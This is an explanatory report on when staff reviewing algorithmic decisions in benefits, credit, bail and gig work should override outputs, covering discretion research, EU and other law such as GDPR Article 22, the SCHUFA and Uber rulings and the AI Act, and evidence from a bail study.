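# When staff should challenge algorithmic decisions, and how much discretion they should have

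## What staff are asked to do when an algorithm advises or decides

Public agencies, courts, banks and employers increasingly use algorithms when deciding who gets a benefit, bail, a loan or a job interview. An algorithm here means any computer procedure that turns data about a person into a result that a decision can be based on. It may be a set of if-then rules written by hand or a statistical model trained on past cases. Many of these organisations keep a member of staff involved in the decision, sometimes because the law requires it.

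The algorithm's *output* is the score, flag, ranking, recommendation or draft decision it gives that staff member. The *reviewer* is the staff member who sees the output and can accept or change it, and the *affected person* is the person whose benefit, liberty, loan, job or care is at stake. An *override* is a decision by the reviewer that departs from what the algorithm recommends. How often reviewers should override, and on what grounds, depends on how much *discretion* they should have, meaning room to choose between lawful outcomes based on the individual case.

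### One case from data to decision

Public employment services in several countries use algorithms to help decide which job seekers to send on training courses. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) breaks that process into steps. A job seeker's situation includes their qualifications, health, family and plans, but the system holds only some information about them, such as age, gender, care duties and previous employment. The algorithm uses these data to compute a prediction, for instance the probability that the person will find work within three months. The prediction is then turned into a recommendation, such as a funded place on a course. An officer who knows the labour market but is not an expert in algorithms reviews the recommendation and makes the final choice. The last step is the outcome, which is whether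 the person has a job some months later.

The officer can add something because the data leave out much of the job seeker's life. In conversation she may learn that the job seeker has a firm offer starting next month, which makes the course pointless. But the organisation may have left other facts out of the system on purpose, such as race, and an officer can act on those without noticing. Tschiatschek and colleagues allow for both possibilities, and nothing in the process guarantees that the useful knowledge will outweigh the prejudice.

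Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a choice of aims, which is easy to overlook. A low probability of finding work does not settle whether someone should get a course. Somebody has to decide whether the money goes to people with the worst prospects or to people whom a course would help most, and front-desk staff rarely make that decision. Tschiatschek and colleagues call the person who sets such aims and picks the algorithm the strategic decision-maker, and the reviewer the practical decision-maker. If reviewers may override recommendations as they like, the strategic decision-maker no longer controls what the system achieves. Even with a cap on the share of recommendations that reviewers may change, a strategic decision-maker who ignores how reviewers will behave can choose the wrong algorithm. Reviewers also need to be told the aims before they can serve them.

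The form of the output determines how much of this chain is left to the reviewer. A score leaves the choice of action open. A ranking orders applicants relative to one another, so moving one up moves another down. A flag marks some cases for attention. A recommendation names an action, and a draft decision needs only a signature. When the decision is fully automated, staff get involved when somebody objects.

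### Discretion at the front desk

Public administration researchers were studying how much low-ranking staff decide long before algorithms became a concern. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) called public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion "street-level bureaucrats", such as teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and health workers. He argued that their decisions, routines and shortcuts "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, a legislature may define who qualifies for welfare, but a caseworker decides whether a particular applicant, given their papers, receives it.

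Lipsky thought tighter rules often fail to end discretion. In most American welfare departments the regulations were encyclopedic and constantly changing, so staff could apply only the most basic of them consistently and had to be selective about the rest. Some situations are too complicated for any set of instructions, and some tasks require a response to the person as well as to the category. For example, people want sentencing to be equal but also to take account of the particular offender. Lipsky added a less flattering reason, which is that discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the worker holds the key to their well-being.

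Street-level staff have more cases than time, so they process people in bulk, using fair shortcuts at best and favouritism and stereotyping at worst. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its housing projects racially, adopted a rule that applicants would get offers only from the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Some staff used their discretion to defeat the rule because they wanted to keep steering the elderly white poor, their traditional clientele, to the better projects. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, handled everyone else routinely, and took advantage of an office so swamped that files went missing. Lipsky generalised from observations of very different jobs and conceded that the pattern fits some better than others, but the Boston case shows that giving staff more discretion is not always better for the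 people they serve.

### Discretion at the designer's desk

Computers changed who holds this power. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced this change in the Dutch student grant system. In its early decades, officials knew many of the students and judged each application personally. They gave women less, reasoning that women could sew their own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

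In the mid-1960s the agency began to mechanise. At first the computers stored records and printed letters, but automating one step meant standardising the one before it, which left officials less discretion. By the early 1980s the official formally responsible for assessing an application did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. After a 1986 statute set out the assessment in detail, clerks typed in forms, and a person judged a case only if the student objected. As students began to enter their own data, the clerks began to disappear too. A system-level bureaucracy was emerging, in which nobody handles ordinary individual cases and the central staff are those who design and link the computer systems.

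A computer program is not influenced by seeing who came by car, which is a real gain. The other case, speeding fines, shows the loss. A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. After 1990, cameras and a central collection agency imposed a fixed amount whatever the circumstances, and neither the law nor the organisation allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

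On Bovens and Zouridis' account, this process moved discretion to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who decide how to define a vague term and how to turn a statute into a decision tree. The designers of the student grant system, for example, programmed one reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected. Their misreading applied to everyone the rule covered, not just one caseworker's caseload. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes how a front-line official could soften a rule for one person, while softening a coded rule means redesigning the system.

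Bovens and Zouridis limited the argument to large "decision-making factories" that apply detailed law to thousands of similar cases, and left open whether it would extend to teaching, nursing or policing. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) looked again at these factories and found the shift well advanced. Computers made 77 percent of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014, and they decide about 90 percent of some 11 million tax returns a year. The systems also determine which cases are left to staff, typically those flagged by a fraud rule or those where a child was born abroad and the data are missing.

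Zouridis and colleagues also report contrary research, in which inspectors found ways to protect their room for judgement and discretion was hidden rather than gone. Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, review a long dispute over whether technology curtails or enables front-line judgement. They conclude that the effect depends heavily on the task, and that AI redistributes discretion between levels of an organisation more than it adds or removes it. That seems the safer reading, and it implies that designing a review starts with asking what the system's designers have already settled, and then what the reviewer may still change.

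*Street-Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) extends the comparison to software that now deals with the public directly. The term refers to systems that fill the gap between a general policy and a decision about a particular person. The paper's central point is that people and algorithms differ in when they can adjust to an unfamiliar case. When Facebook's human moderators had to apply a breastfeeding exception to the ban on nudity, they met pictures that nobody had foreseen, such as ones in which the baby was not actually eating. They could work out what the exception was for and refine it before ruling on a picture. A trained classifier applies the boundary it already has, possibly with high confidence, and that boundary changes only afterwards, if someone reports the mistake and developers retrain the system.

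The contrast fits the classifiers of 2019 better than current language models, which can reason through an unfamiliar case in text before they answer. It still holds for the many scoring tools that don't do this, and even a system that reasons can't consider a fact it was never given. In bail hearings, one of Alkhatib and Bernstein's examples, an algorithm estimates whether a defendant will return to court, and a judge who can hear what is unusual about the defendant decides what to do with the estimate.

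### An invented benefits agency

In an invented example, a benefits agency uses a tool to check 10,000 renewals a month. The tool flags 500 of them and recommends stopping payment. The recommendation is right in 400 cases, because the person no longer qualifies. It is wrong in the other 100, where stopping payment would take money from someone entitled to it. Staff can't tell from the screen which recommendations are wrong.

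A reviewer who accepts every flag will stop 100 payments that should continue, while rejecting every flag will leave 400 running that should end. Overriding more flags does not help by itself. A reviewer who overrode 100 flags at random would, on average, spare 20 people a wrong decision and reverse 80 correct ones. Review improves on the tool only if the reviewer can tell which flags are wrong, or can find information that shows it.

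Some of the people whose 9,500 renewals the tool did not flag may no longer qualify, but staff who see only flagged cases cannot correct these errors. Perfect review of the 500 flagged renewals would prevent all the wrongful stops but catch none of the missed cases. Here a missed case costs the agency money. If the tool instead flagged people for extra help, the people it missed would go without that help.

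### Three positions on when to challenge

Under *exception-only review*, staff follow the output unless something about it or the case looks anomalous. The agency's reviewer would routinely stop payment on most of the 500 flags. She would hold off if, for example, the tool seemed to have merged the records of two people with the same name. She would also hold off in a *broken-leg case*, where the algorithm does not take into account a rare, decisive fact.

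Under *discretionary review*, staff judge every case themselves and treat the algorithm's output as one piece of evidence. The reviewer would read all 500 files, weigh each flag alongside the other evidence, and stop a payment only if she concluded that the person no longer qualified. She would give ordinary-looking flags the same attention as strange ones.

In the *counterpart role*, the reviewer deals directly with the affected person. She hears that person's side, answers questions about the decision, and can act on what she learns. At the agency, she would contact people before their payments stopped, explain what the tool had found, and listen to their replies. If a person's reply was convincing, she could keep the payments going or escalate the case within the agency on that person's behalf.

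### Errors of trust, and what review is for

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe it as over-reliance that can persist despite contradictory information, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports it in both novices and experts. An officer at the benefits agency could stop a payment even though a payslip in the file contradicts the flag. An officer with access to all the renewals could also pass over a doubtful one because the tool didn't flag it. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject outputs even where the algorithm does better than the person. An officer with this habit would override many of the 400 correct flags and might well see this as independent thinking.

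*Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior, that can question the actor and pass judgement. An officer who has to defend a stopped payment before a tribunal that can reverse it is accountable in this sense. An agency that only publishes its monthly flag counts is transparent. This may help a forum do its work, but it doesn't require anyone to answer to one.

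*Meaningful human control* began as a demand in the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned it into two conditions. Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons, and tracing requires that its results can be traced to people who understand the system and can answer for those results. Having a person in the process is not enough, because that person may have a causal effect on the result but lack the information or options to influence it, as when the whole task is to push a button whenever a light goes on. The Dutch grant officials of the early 1980s were close to that position, since they were formally responsible for each assessment and had a button to accept it.

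## What the law requires of a human reviewer

An official who only presses a button to accept the computer's proposal would not satisfy European data protection law today. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the EU since 2018, restricts decisions made without meaningful human judgement. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for the tools. Both laws limit how an organisation may put the three positions into practice, but neither requires a particular one.

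### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Although worded as a right, the provision works as a prohibition. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that an organisation can infringe it even if nobody invokes it.

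Under the exceptions in Article 22(2), an organisation may fully automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising the automation must provide at least the same rights.

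Most disputes are about the word "solely" in Article 22. Joint guidelines from the European data protection authorities require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and an organisation can't escape the article "by fabricating human involvement" (quoted in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, Dutch draft guidance, 2025). Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš explains in a Dutch case note, *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023).

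An organisation can therefore comply in two ways. It can give a reviewer real power over every case, so that the decision is no longer solely automated, or it can automate under one of the exceptions and have staff ready to deal with people who object. In the second case, the law creates something like the counterpart role, because someone has to hear the affected person and be able to change the result. In the first case, Article 22 gives the affected person no right to be heard. The regulation treats the reviewer's judgement as a sufficient safeguard, so it is important that the reviewer actually exercises it.

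The invented benefits agency would probably need both routes. If its reviewers examined all 500 flags properly, those decisions would fall outside Article 22. The other 9,500 renewals go through without human review, and Article 22(1) is not limited to unfavourable decisions, so the agency would be wise to have a statute that authorises automatic renewal.

### When the score is already the decision

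Many organisations buy scores from another company and leave the final decision to their own staff. The CJEU's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, concerned this arrangement. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit information company, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

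The CJEU went through the three conditions in Article 22(1):

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to cover the calculation of a probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the Wiesbaden court's findings, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, so the score affected applicants significantly.

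The court concluded that where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself the automated decision. It reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its scores, and the bank couldn't explain it either because it generally doesn't have that information. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German statute on scoring provided one.

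Under the ruling, an output can fall within Article 22 even if a human later signs off on the decision. If a bank employee has full authority to lend but turns down nearly everyone below the cut-off, the score effectively determines the outcome. A Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) pointed out that this conclusion depends on a factual finding about how strongly lenders rely on the score. The same score could fall outside Article 22 if lenders treated it as one consideration among several.

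The CJEU gave no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, and it is hard to see how it could have, because careful review and no review can produce nearly the same acceptance rate. If a tool is right about 490 out of 500 flags, a reviewer who investigates every case without error will accept 98 percent of them, and one who accepts every flag without opening a file will accept 100 percent. It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies when a single organisation runs the tool and makes the decision. The argument about the missing explanation is weaker there, because the organisation can find out how its own tool works.

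### What Uber could not prove

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide what counts as proof of real review. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, that a specialised team then investigated under internal protocols, and that two members of the team had to agree before an account was deactivated. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

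On 4 April 2023 the appeal court reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced these decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary adds that the team worked from Kraków and that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than symbolic. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which staff talked to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed that driver in person before the deactivation, and the court thought this made real human intervention plausible.

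So one conversation satisfied the court, while a protocol and a second signature did not. This supports the counterpart role, but the court was deciding whether staff had really intervened. It did not hold that every review needs an interview, and records showing that reviewers had checked trip data and cleared some drivers might also have persuaded it.

Drivers in London also asked Uber and its competitor Ola how their algorithms matched drivers with passengers, set fares and calculated fraud scores. The court largely granted these requests. Metikoš reports that the companies had to disclose the factors they used and their relative weights, at an aggregated level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. The companies could not use trade secrets to justify withholding everything. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000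 in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

But the appeal court held that this right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions. Metikoš thinks the text of the GDPR allows a broader reading, and points out that in 2020 the Austrian data protection authority granted such a request for a decision that was not solely automated. The narrow reading oddly means that a company that adds a meaningful reviewer no longer owes the explanation under this provision, even where the algorithm did most of the assessment. The driver may then learn less about the score behind the decision.

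The largest sanction so far concerns decisions made with no human reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, following a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. Uber's systems had automatically blocked accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator. Uber did this from 2018 to 2022 and has since stopped, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber is appealing. Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that a spokesperson told Reuters the company's policies include human reviews.

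The authority counted temporary blocks as automated decisions because drivers can't earn through Uber while their accounts are blocked. On that view, a person has to review the case before the harm occurs. A benefits agency would have the same problem if it suspended payments as soon as the tool flagged someone and staff checked the file two weeks later.

### Five abilities in the AI Act

The GDPR regulates the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act regulates the system that staff have to oversee. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used for public benefits, credit scoring, recruitment and the courts. A tool that only executes rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act, but the GDPR would still apply to it.

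Article 14(4) lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", and the company that supplies the system must build it to make them possible.

| Item | What the overseer must be able to do | Position it supports |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it so as to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance | Exception-only review |
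| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions | Discretionary review |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly, using the interpretation tools available | Discretionary review, and to a lesser degree exception-only review |
| (d) | Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output | Discretionary review and the counterpart role |
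| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or bring it safely to a halt | Exception-only review, for failures of the whole system |

Item (a) is the Act's closest provision to exception-only review, but the anomalies it refers to are faults in the system's performance. A broken-leg case need not involve any fault, because the benefits tool could work exactly as designed and still lack the decisive fact. Item (d) covers such cases because it lets the overseer disregard the output "in any particular situation" without first finding a malfunction. An organisation that allowed overrides only for technical errors would be applying item (a) but ignoring item (d).

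Item (b) is harder to combine with exception-only review, in which staff follow ordinary-looking outputs as a matter of policy. A defender could reply that staff over-rely on a tool only if they trust it more than they should. The Act doesn't settle this, because it requires awareness of the tendency to over-rely but sets no limit on how often staff may accept an output. Item (c) matters most to a reviewer who weighs the output against other evidence, because she has to know whether a risk score of 7 means a 7 percent chance or the seventh of ten bands. A reviewer who looks only for odd outputs needs some of the same knowledge to recognise them.

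All five items describe abilities, so an overseer could have every one of them, including the ability to override an output, without ever forming her own view. Article 26 goes a little further by requiring the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of the five items mentions talking to the affected person. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain high-risk decisions, even when a member of staff made the decision. The Commission's original proposal did not include this right, an omission Metikoš criticised in 2023. The right partly closes the gap left by the Amsterdam court, but it does not give people a hearing before the decision is made.

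### The Dutch authority's reading

The Dutch data protection authority has gone further than most in explaining what meaningful intervention requires. It consulted on a draft in March 2025 and published the final guidance that July. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises the final version. Under the guidance, reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out, and have genuine authority to override it. Organisations should monitor measures such as override rates. The guidance also covers workload, timing and screen design, because reviewers can make little use of a right to disagree if they don't have time.

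The March draft contains examples that fit each of the three positions. An algorithm may treat an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud when a person would quickly see a misplaced comma, the sort of anomaly exception-only review should catch. In another example, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also wants reviewers to have room to add factors they consider relevant, as in discretionary review. Sometimes they may need to contact the person, for instance when an address field is empty because the address is protected.

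Under the draft, a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether they should take further information into account. This is a serious problem for the strictest form of exception-only review. Staff who are allowed to correct only typing errors would probably fail this test, even if they opened every file. But the authority does not want unlimited discretion. Reviewers have their own biases, data protection law limits how much extra information they may collect, and a request for more information can itself burden the person who receives it.

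The draft treats pressure from superiors as an equally serious problem. In one example, an insurance intermediary instructs both the algorithm's designers and the reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Even with full formal powers, those reviewers may not exercise meaningful judgement.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) acknowledges that it does not explain when the outcome of a process is a "decision" or when it affects someone significantly. The SCHUFA ruling depended on these two questions, and an organisation whose tool only flags people for further checks needs answers to both.

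The authority had partly answered them for government agencies in an earlier opinion. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), it accepted that agencies may use automated risk selection without specific legislation if people then assess the selected cases in a meaningful way. A letter of 8 August 2025 applied this to the Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, and asked it for a plan. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) set four conditions:

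- The organisation has investigated the risk of discrimination and dealt with it.
- It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs all the same.
- Significant consequences of being selected begin only after meaningful human intervention.
- Selection does not automatically have other significant consequences.

In its reply, the Belastingdienst listed the authority's three concerns: that the tax administration might be unable to show that its selection criteria were objective and lawful, that it did not regularly check for discrimination, and that human intervention after selection was not always meaningful, or the administration could not yet demonstrate that it was. The last concern resembles Uber's difficulty in Amsterdam, because an organisation that says its staff review cases properly has to be able to prove it.

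The third and fourth conditions are the most useful for designing a review. A flag that only sends a renewal to an officer can meet both. If the same flag also held back this month's payment, it would have a significant consequence before anyone had reviewed the case. Telling other departments that the person is a suspected fraudster could breach the fourth condition, even if the officer later cleared them.

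### Changes under way, and rules elsewhere

Both European laws may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land, it would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would state that an organisation may automate a decision even if a person could have made it. That would make the contract exception easier to rely on and the second route, automation with review on request, more attractive. PPC Land still treated this as a proposal in August 2026, so the existing Article 22 remains the safer basis for designing a review.

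Under the AI Act as adopted, Article 14 would begin to apply to most of the high-risk uses discussed here on 2 August 2026. The Commission's package proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest. An organisation should check the Act's current text for the date that applies to its system. The GDPR's requirements already apply.

The United Kingdom has already moved towards review on request. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with a test of whether there is "meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, so a reviewer who relies heavily on a score is at more risk of failing it. Failing has milder consequences than in the EU, because unless sensitive data are involved, an organisation may generally automate significant decisions as long as it informs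 people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

California's privacy regulations contain the most explicit definition of a reviewer's job. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Requiring reviewers to consider other relevant information comes close to making discretionary review the legal standard. A business that doesn't meet the definition may still automate, but from January 2027 it must give people notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a way to opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

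Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases the reviewer's role on the stakes, sorting systems into four impact levels. Federal departments may let systems decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Quebec's private-sector privacy law requires that anyone subject to a fully automated decision have the chance to submit observations to a staff member who is in a position to review it.

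### The choices that remain

An EU organisation that prefers exception-only review has to decide what can count as an exception. If reviewers see the relevant facts and can act on any of them, including facts unrelated to a malfunction, the arrangement may qualify as meaningful intervention. But it will be hard to defend, because a reviewer who quickly accepts ordinary cases leaves little evidence that she considered them. The organisation can instead rely on an Article 22(2) exception and openly treat the process as automated, with a proper procedure for objections.

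Discretionary review fits the wording of the rules best, but the rules leave its details to the organisation. A reviewer may look at the output before or after forming her own view. She may give it a lot of weight or very little, as long as it does not determine the result in the way SCHUFA's scores did. No rule discussed here sets a minimum override rate, and a reviewer who agrees with a good tool in nearly every case can be acting lawfully.

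The GDPR and the AI Act mostly do not require organisations to speak to the affected person before the decision, although national administrative law may require a hearing. The fourth Uber driver's case gives organisations a practical reason to do so anyway.

The largest gap in the law is that neither Article 22 nor Article 14 requires a reviewer's decisions to be better than the algorithm's. The benefits agency's officers could read every file, weigh every factor and have full authority to override the algorithm, yet still reverse more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

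## Challenging only the outputs that look wrong

Exception-only review responds to the worry that reviewers who disagree freely will reverse more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Its standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A sociologist uses an equation based on a professor's age, subject and introversion to estimate a 90 percent probability that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg, any sensible person would set the equation's prediction aside.

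Most reasons for disagreeing with a formula are weaker than the professor's broken leg. A doctor can confirm the fracture, and it nearly determines where the professor will spend the evening. The formula leaves it out only because so few people in the past data had broken legs. A caseworker's impression that an applicant was evasive is hard to check and only loosely related to eligibility.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, looked at nearly 100 studies that compared experts' judgement with statistical formulas. The formulas did at least as well in virtually all of them. Experts who saw the formula's result and could depart from it as they liked still tended to do worse than if they had followed it, because they identified too many cases as exceptions and more of their changes were wrong than right. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought experts might beat the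 formula if they overrode it more sparingly, but noted that nobody had tested this properly.

Much of the later evidence has the same limitation, because researchers have mostly studied staff with wide freedom to override. Such studies show what can go wrong without a restriction, but they don't quite show that the restriction works.

### What should make a reviewer look twice

"Challenge it if it looks wrong" is too vague an instruction for the officers at the invented benefits agency. They need triggers that two officers would apply in the same way:

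- The data are impossible or missing. A claimant's birth date lies in the future, or the income field shows zero although the file contains payslips. The officer can correct the entry and run the tool again, as caseworkers at the Swedish public employment service can, according to Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*.
- The case is unlike those the tool was built on. For example, developers trained the tool on employees' wage records, and this claimant lives on book royalties.
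- The tool's data leave out a decisive fact. The "income" that led to the flag was a compensation payment that the law disregards, and a letter in the file proves it. This is the broken-leg case.
- The tool's confidence is low, for instance because the score is only just past the cut-off. Officers can use this trigger only if they see the score. The Swedish caseworkers see a recommended category and nothing else.
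- The rate of outputs changes suddenly. If the tool flags 500 renewals in most months and 900 in this one, someone should find out why before officers act on the flags. An officer reading one file can't see the jump, so a supervisor has to watch the totals.

A trigger justifies a closer look, but sometimes nothing more. A missing phone number doesn't affect whether someone qualifies, and a claimant with an unusual job may still earn too much.

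### How sure the reviewer has to be

After the closer look, the officer has to decide whether her doubt is strong enough to act on. Let p be the probability, given everything she has found, that the flag is wrong. Let C_stop be the cost of stopping a payment that should continue, and C_pay the cost of continuing one that should stop. If she follows the flag, the expected cost is p × C_stop. If she overrides it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_pay. She should therefore override when

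p × C_stop > (1 − p) × C_pay,

which is the same as

p > C_pay / (C_pay + C_stop).

If the two errors are equally bad, she should override the flag when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 50 percent. If a wrongful stop is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 3), or 25 percent.

At this agency 100 of the 500 flags are wrong, so an ordinary flag has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. That is below both thresholds, so it makes sense to follow ordinary flags here. But if a wrongful stop is more than four times as bad as the opposite error, as it plausibly is for a family that pays its rent from the benefit, the threshold drops below 20 percent. Under the rule, the officer should then override every flag she knows nothing special about. In that case the agency shouldn't let the tool recommend stops at all, and should treat a flag as a reason to investigate.

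The agency should set this ratio, because otherwise each officer will use their own. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) treats a bail judge's willingness to release defendants as this kind of judgment, which weighs the harm from misconduct against the benefit of release. The judges in the study, all from one large American city, received broadly similar defendants, but their release rates ranged from just above 70 percent to over 95 percent.

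The ratio also affects how the agency should judge its officers, because counting errors is a fair test of overrides only when the two kinds of error are about equally bad. Suppose one officer reverses 20 wrong flags and 5 right ones. Wrongful stops fall from 100 to 80 and she adds 5 wrongful payments, so total errors among the flagged cases fall from 100 to 85. Another officer reverses 20 wrong flags and 40 right ones, which raises total errors to 120. He has done harm if the two errors are equally bad. But if a wrongful stop is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, total harm falls from 300 units to 280, because the 20 stops he prevents count for 60 units and the 40 payments he adds count for 40. He still improves on the tool, even though his wrong changes outnumber his right ones, as the experts' did in Dawes, Faust and Meehl's review.

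### Whether overrides beat the tool

The bail study is the most careful test so far of unrestricted overrides. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge saw risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation, which the judge could override for any reason. Judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain. The law allowed them to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again before the case ended, so the researchers could measure success by whether either happened.

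But nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Economists call this the *selective labels* problem, because the decision itself determines which cases have a known outcome. Simply checking how low-scoring defendants behaved after release would mislead, since judges may have released the safest of them and detained the rest. Angelova and colleagues dealt with the problem in four steps:

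1. They took all defendants at or below a given risk score, meaning those the algorithm would release if the cut-off were set there.
2. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within a shift. Some judges released nearly everyone in this group and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent. The line's value at that point estimates how the whole group would have behaved, with no outcomes missing.
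3. They repeated this for other cut-offs, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each level of leniency.
4. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order comes out level with it, so the test doesn't count strictness as a mistake.

On this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. An estimated 69 percent did worse than a judge who released the same share of defendants at random. Overall, discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

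These figures depend heavily on the extended line. If we assume instead that all detained defendants would have offended, or that none would have, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. But the result holds up under variations of the method. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse. The 69 percent figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

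According to the study, releasing every defendant would have produced an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent, lower than the 15.9 percent among the defendants whom judges actually released. This reflects very poorly on how the judges chose whom to release, but these are rates per released person. Releasing everyone would still have increased the total number of defendants who missed court or were arrested again.

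The better and worse judges overrode at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so counting overrides would not have distinguished them. They differed in how they used facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. This supports a narrow definition of the broken leg, in which only facts about the defendant being judged may qualify.

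The judges generally decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and the hearings that followed usually lasted less than five minutes, so the study doesn't show how well judges would do after a proper conversation. The city also had something closer to exception-only review. Pretrial officers could recommend an override in specific situations if a supervisor approved, and they did so in about 8 percent of cases. Nearly all of these recommendations were to detain, so a restricted list of exceptions can still produce overrides that mostly go in one direction.

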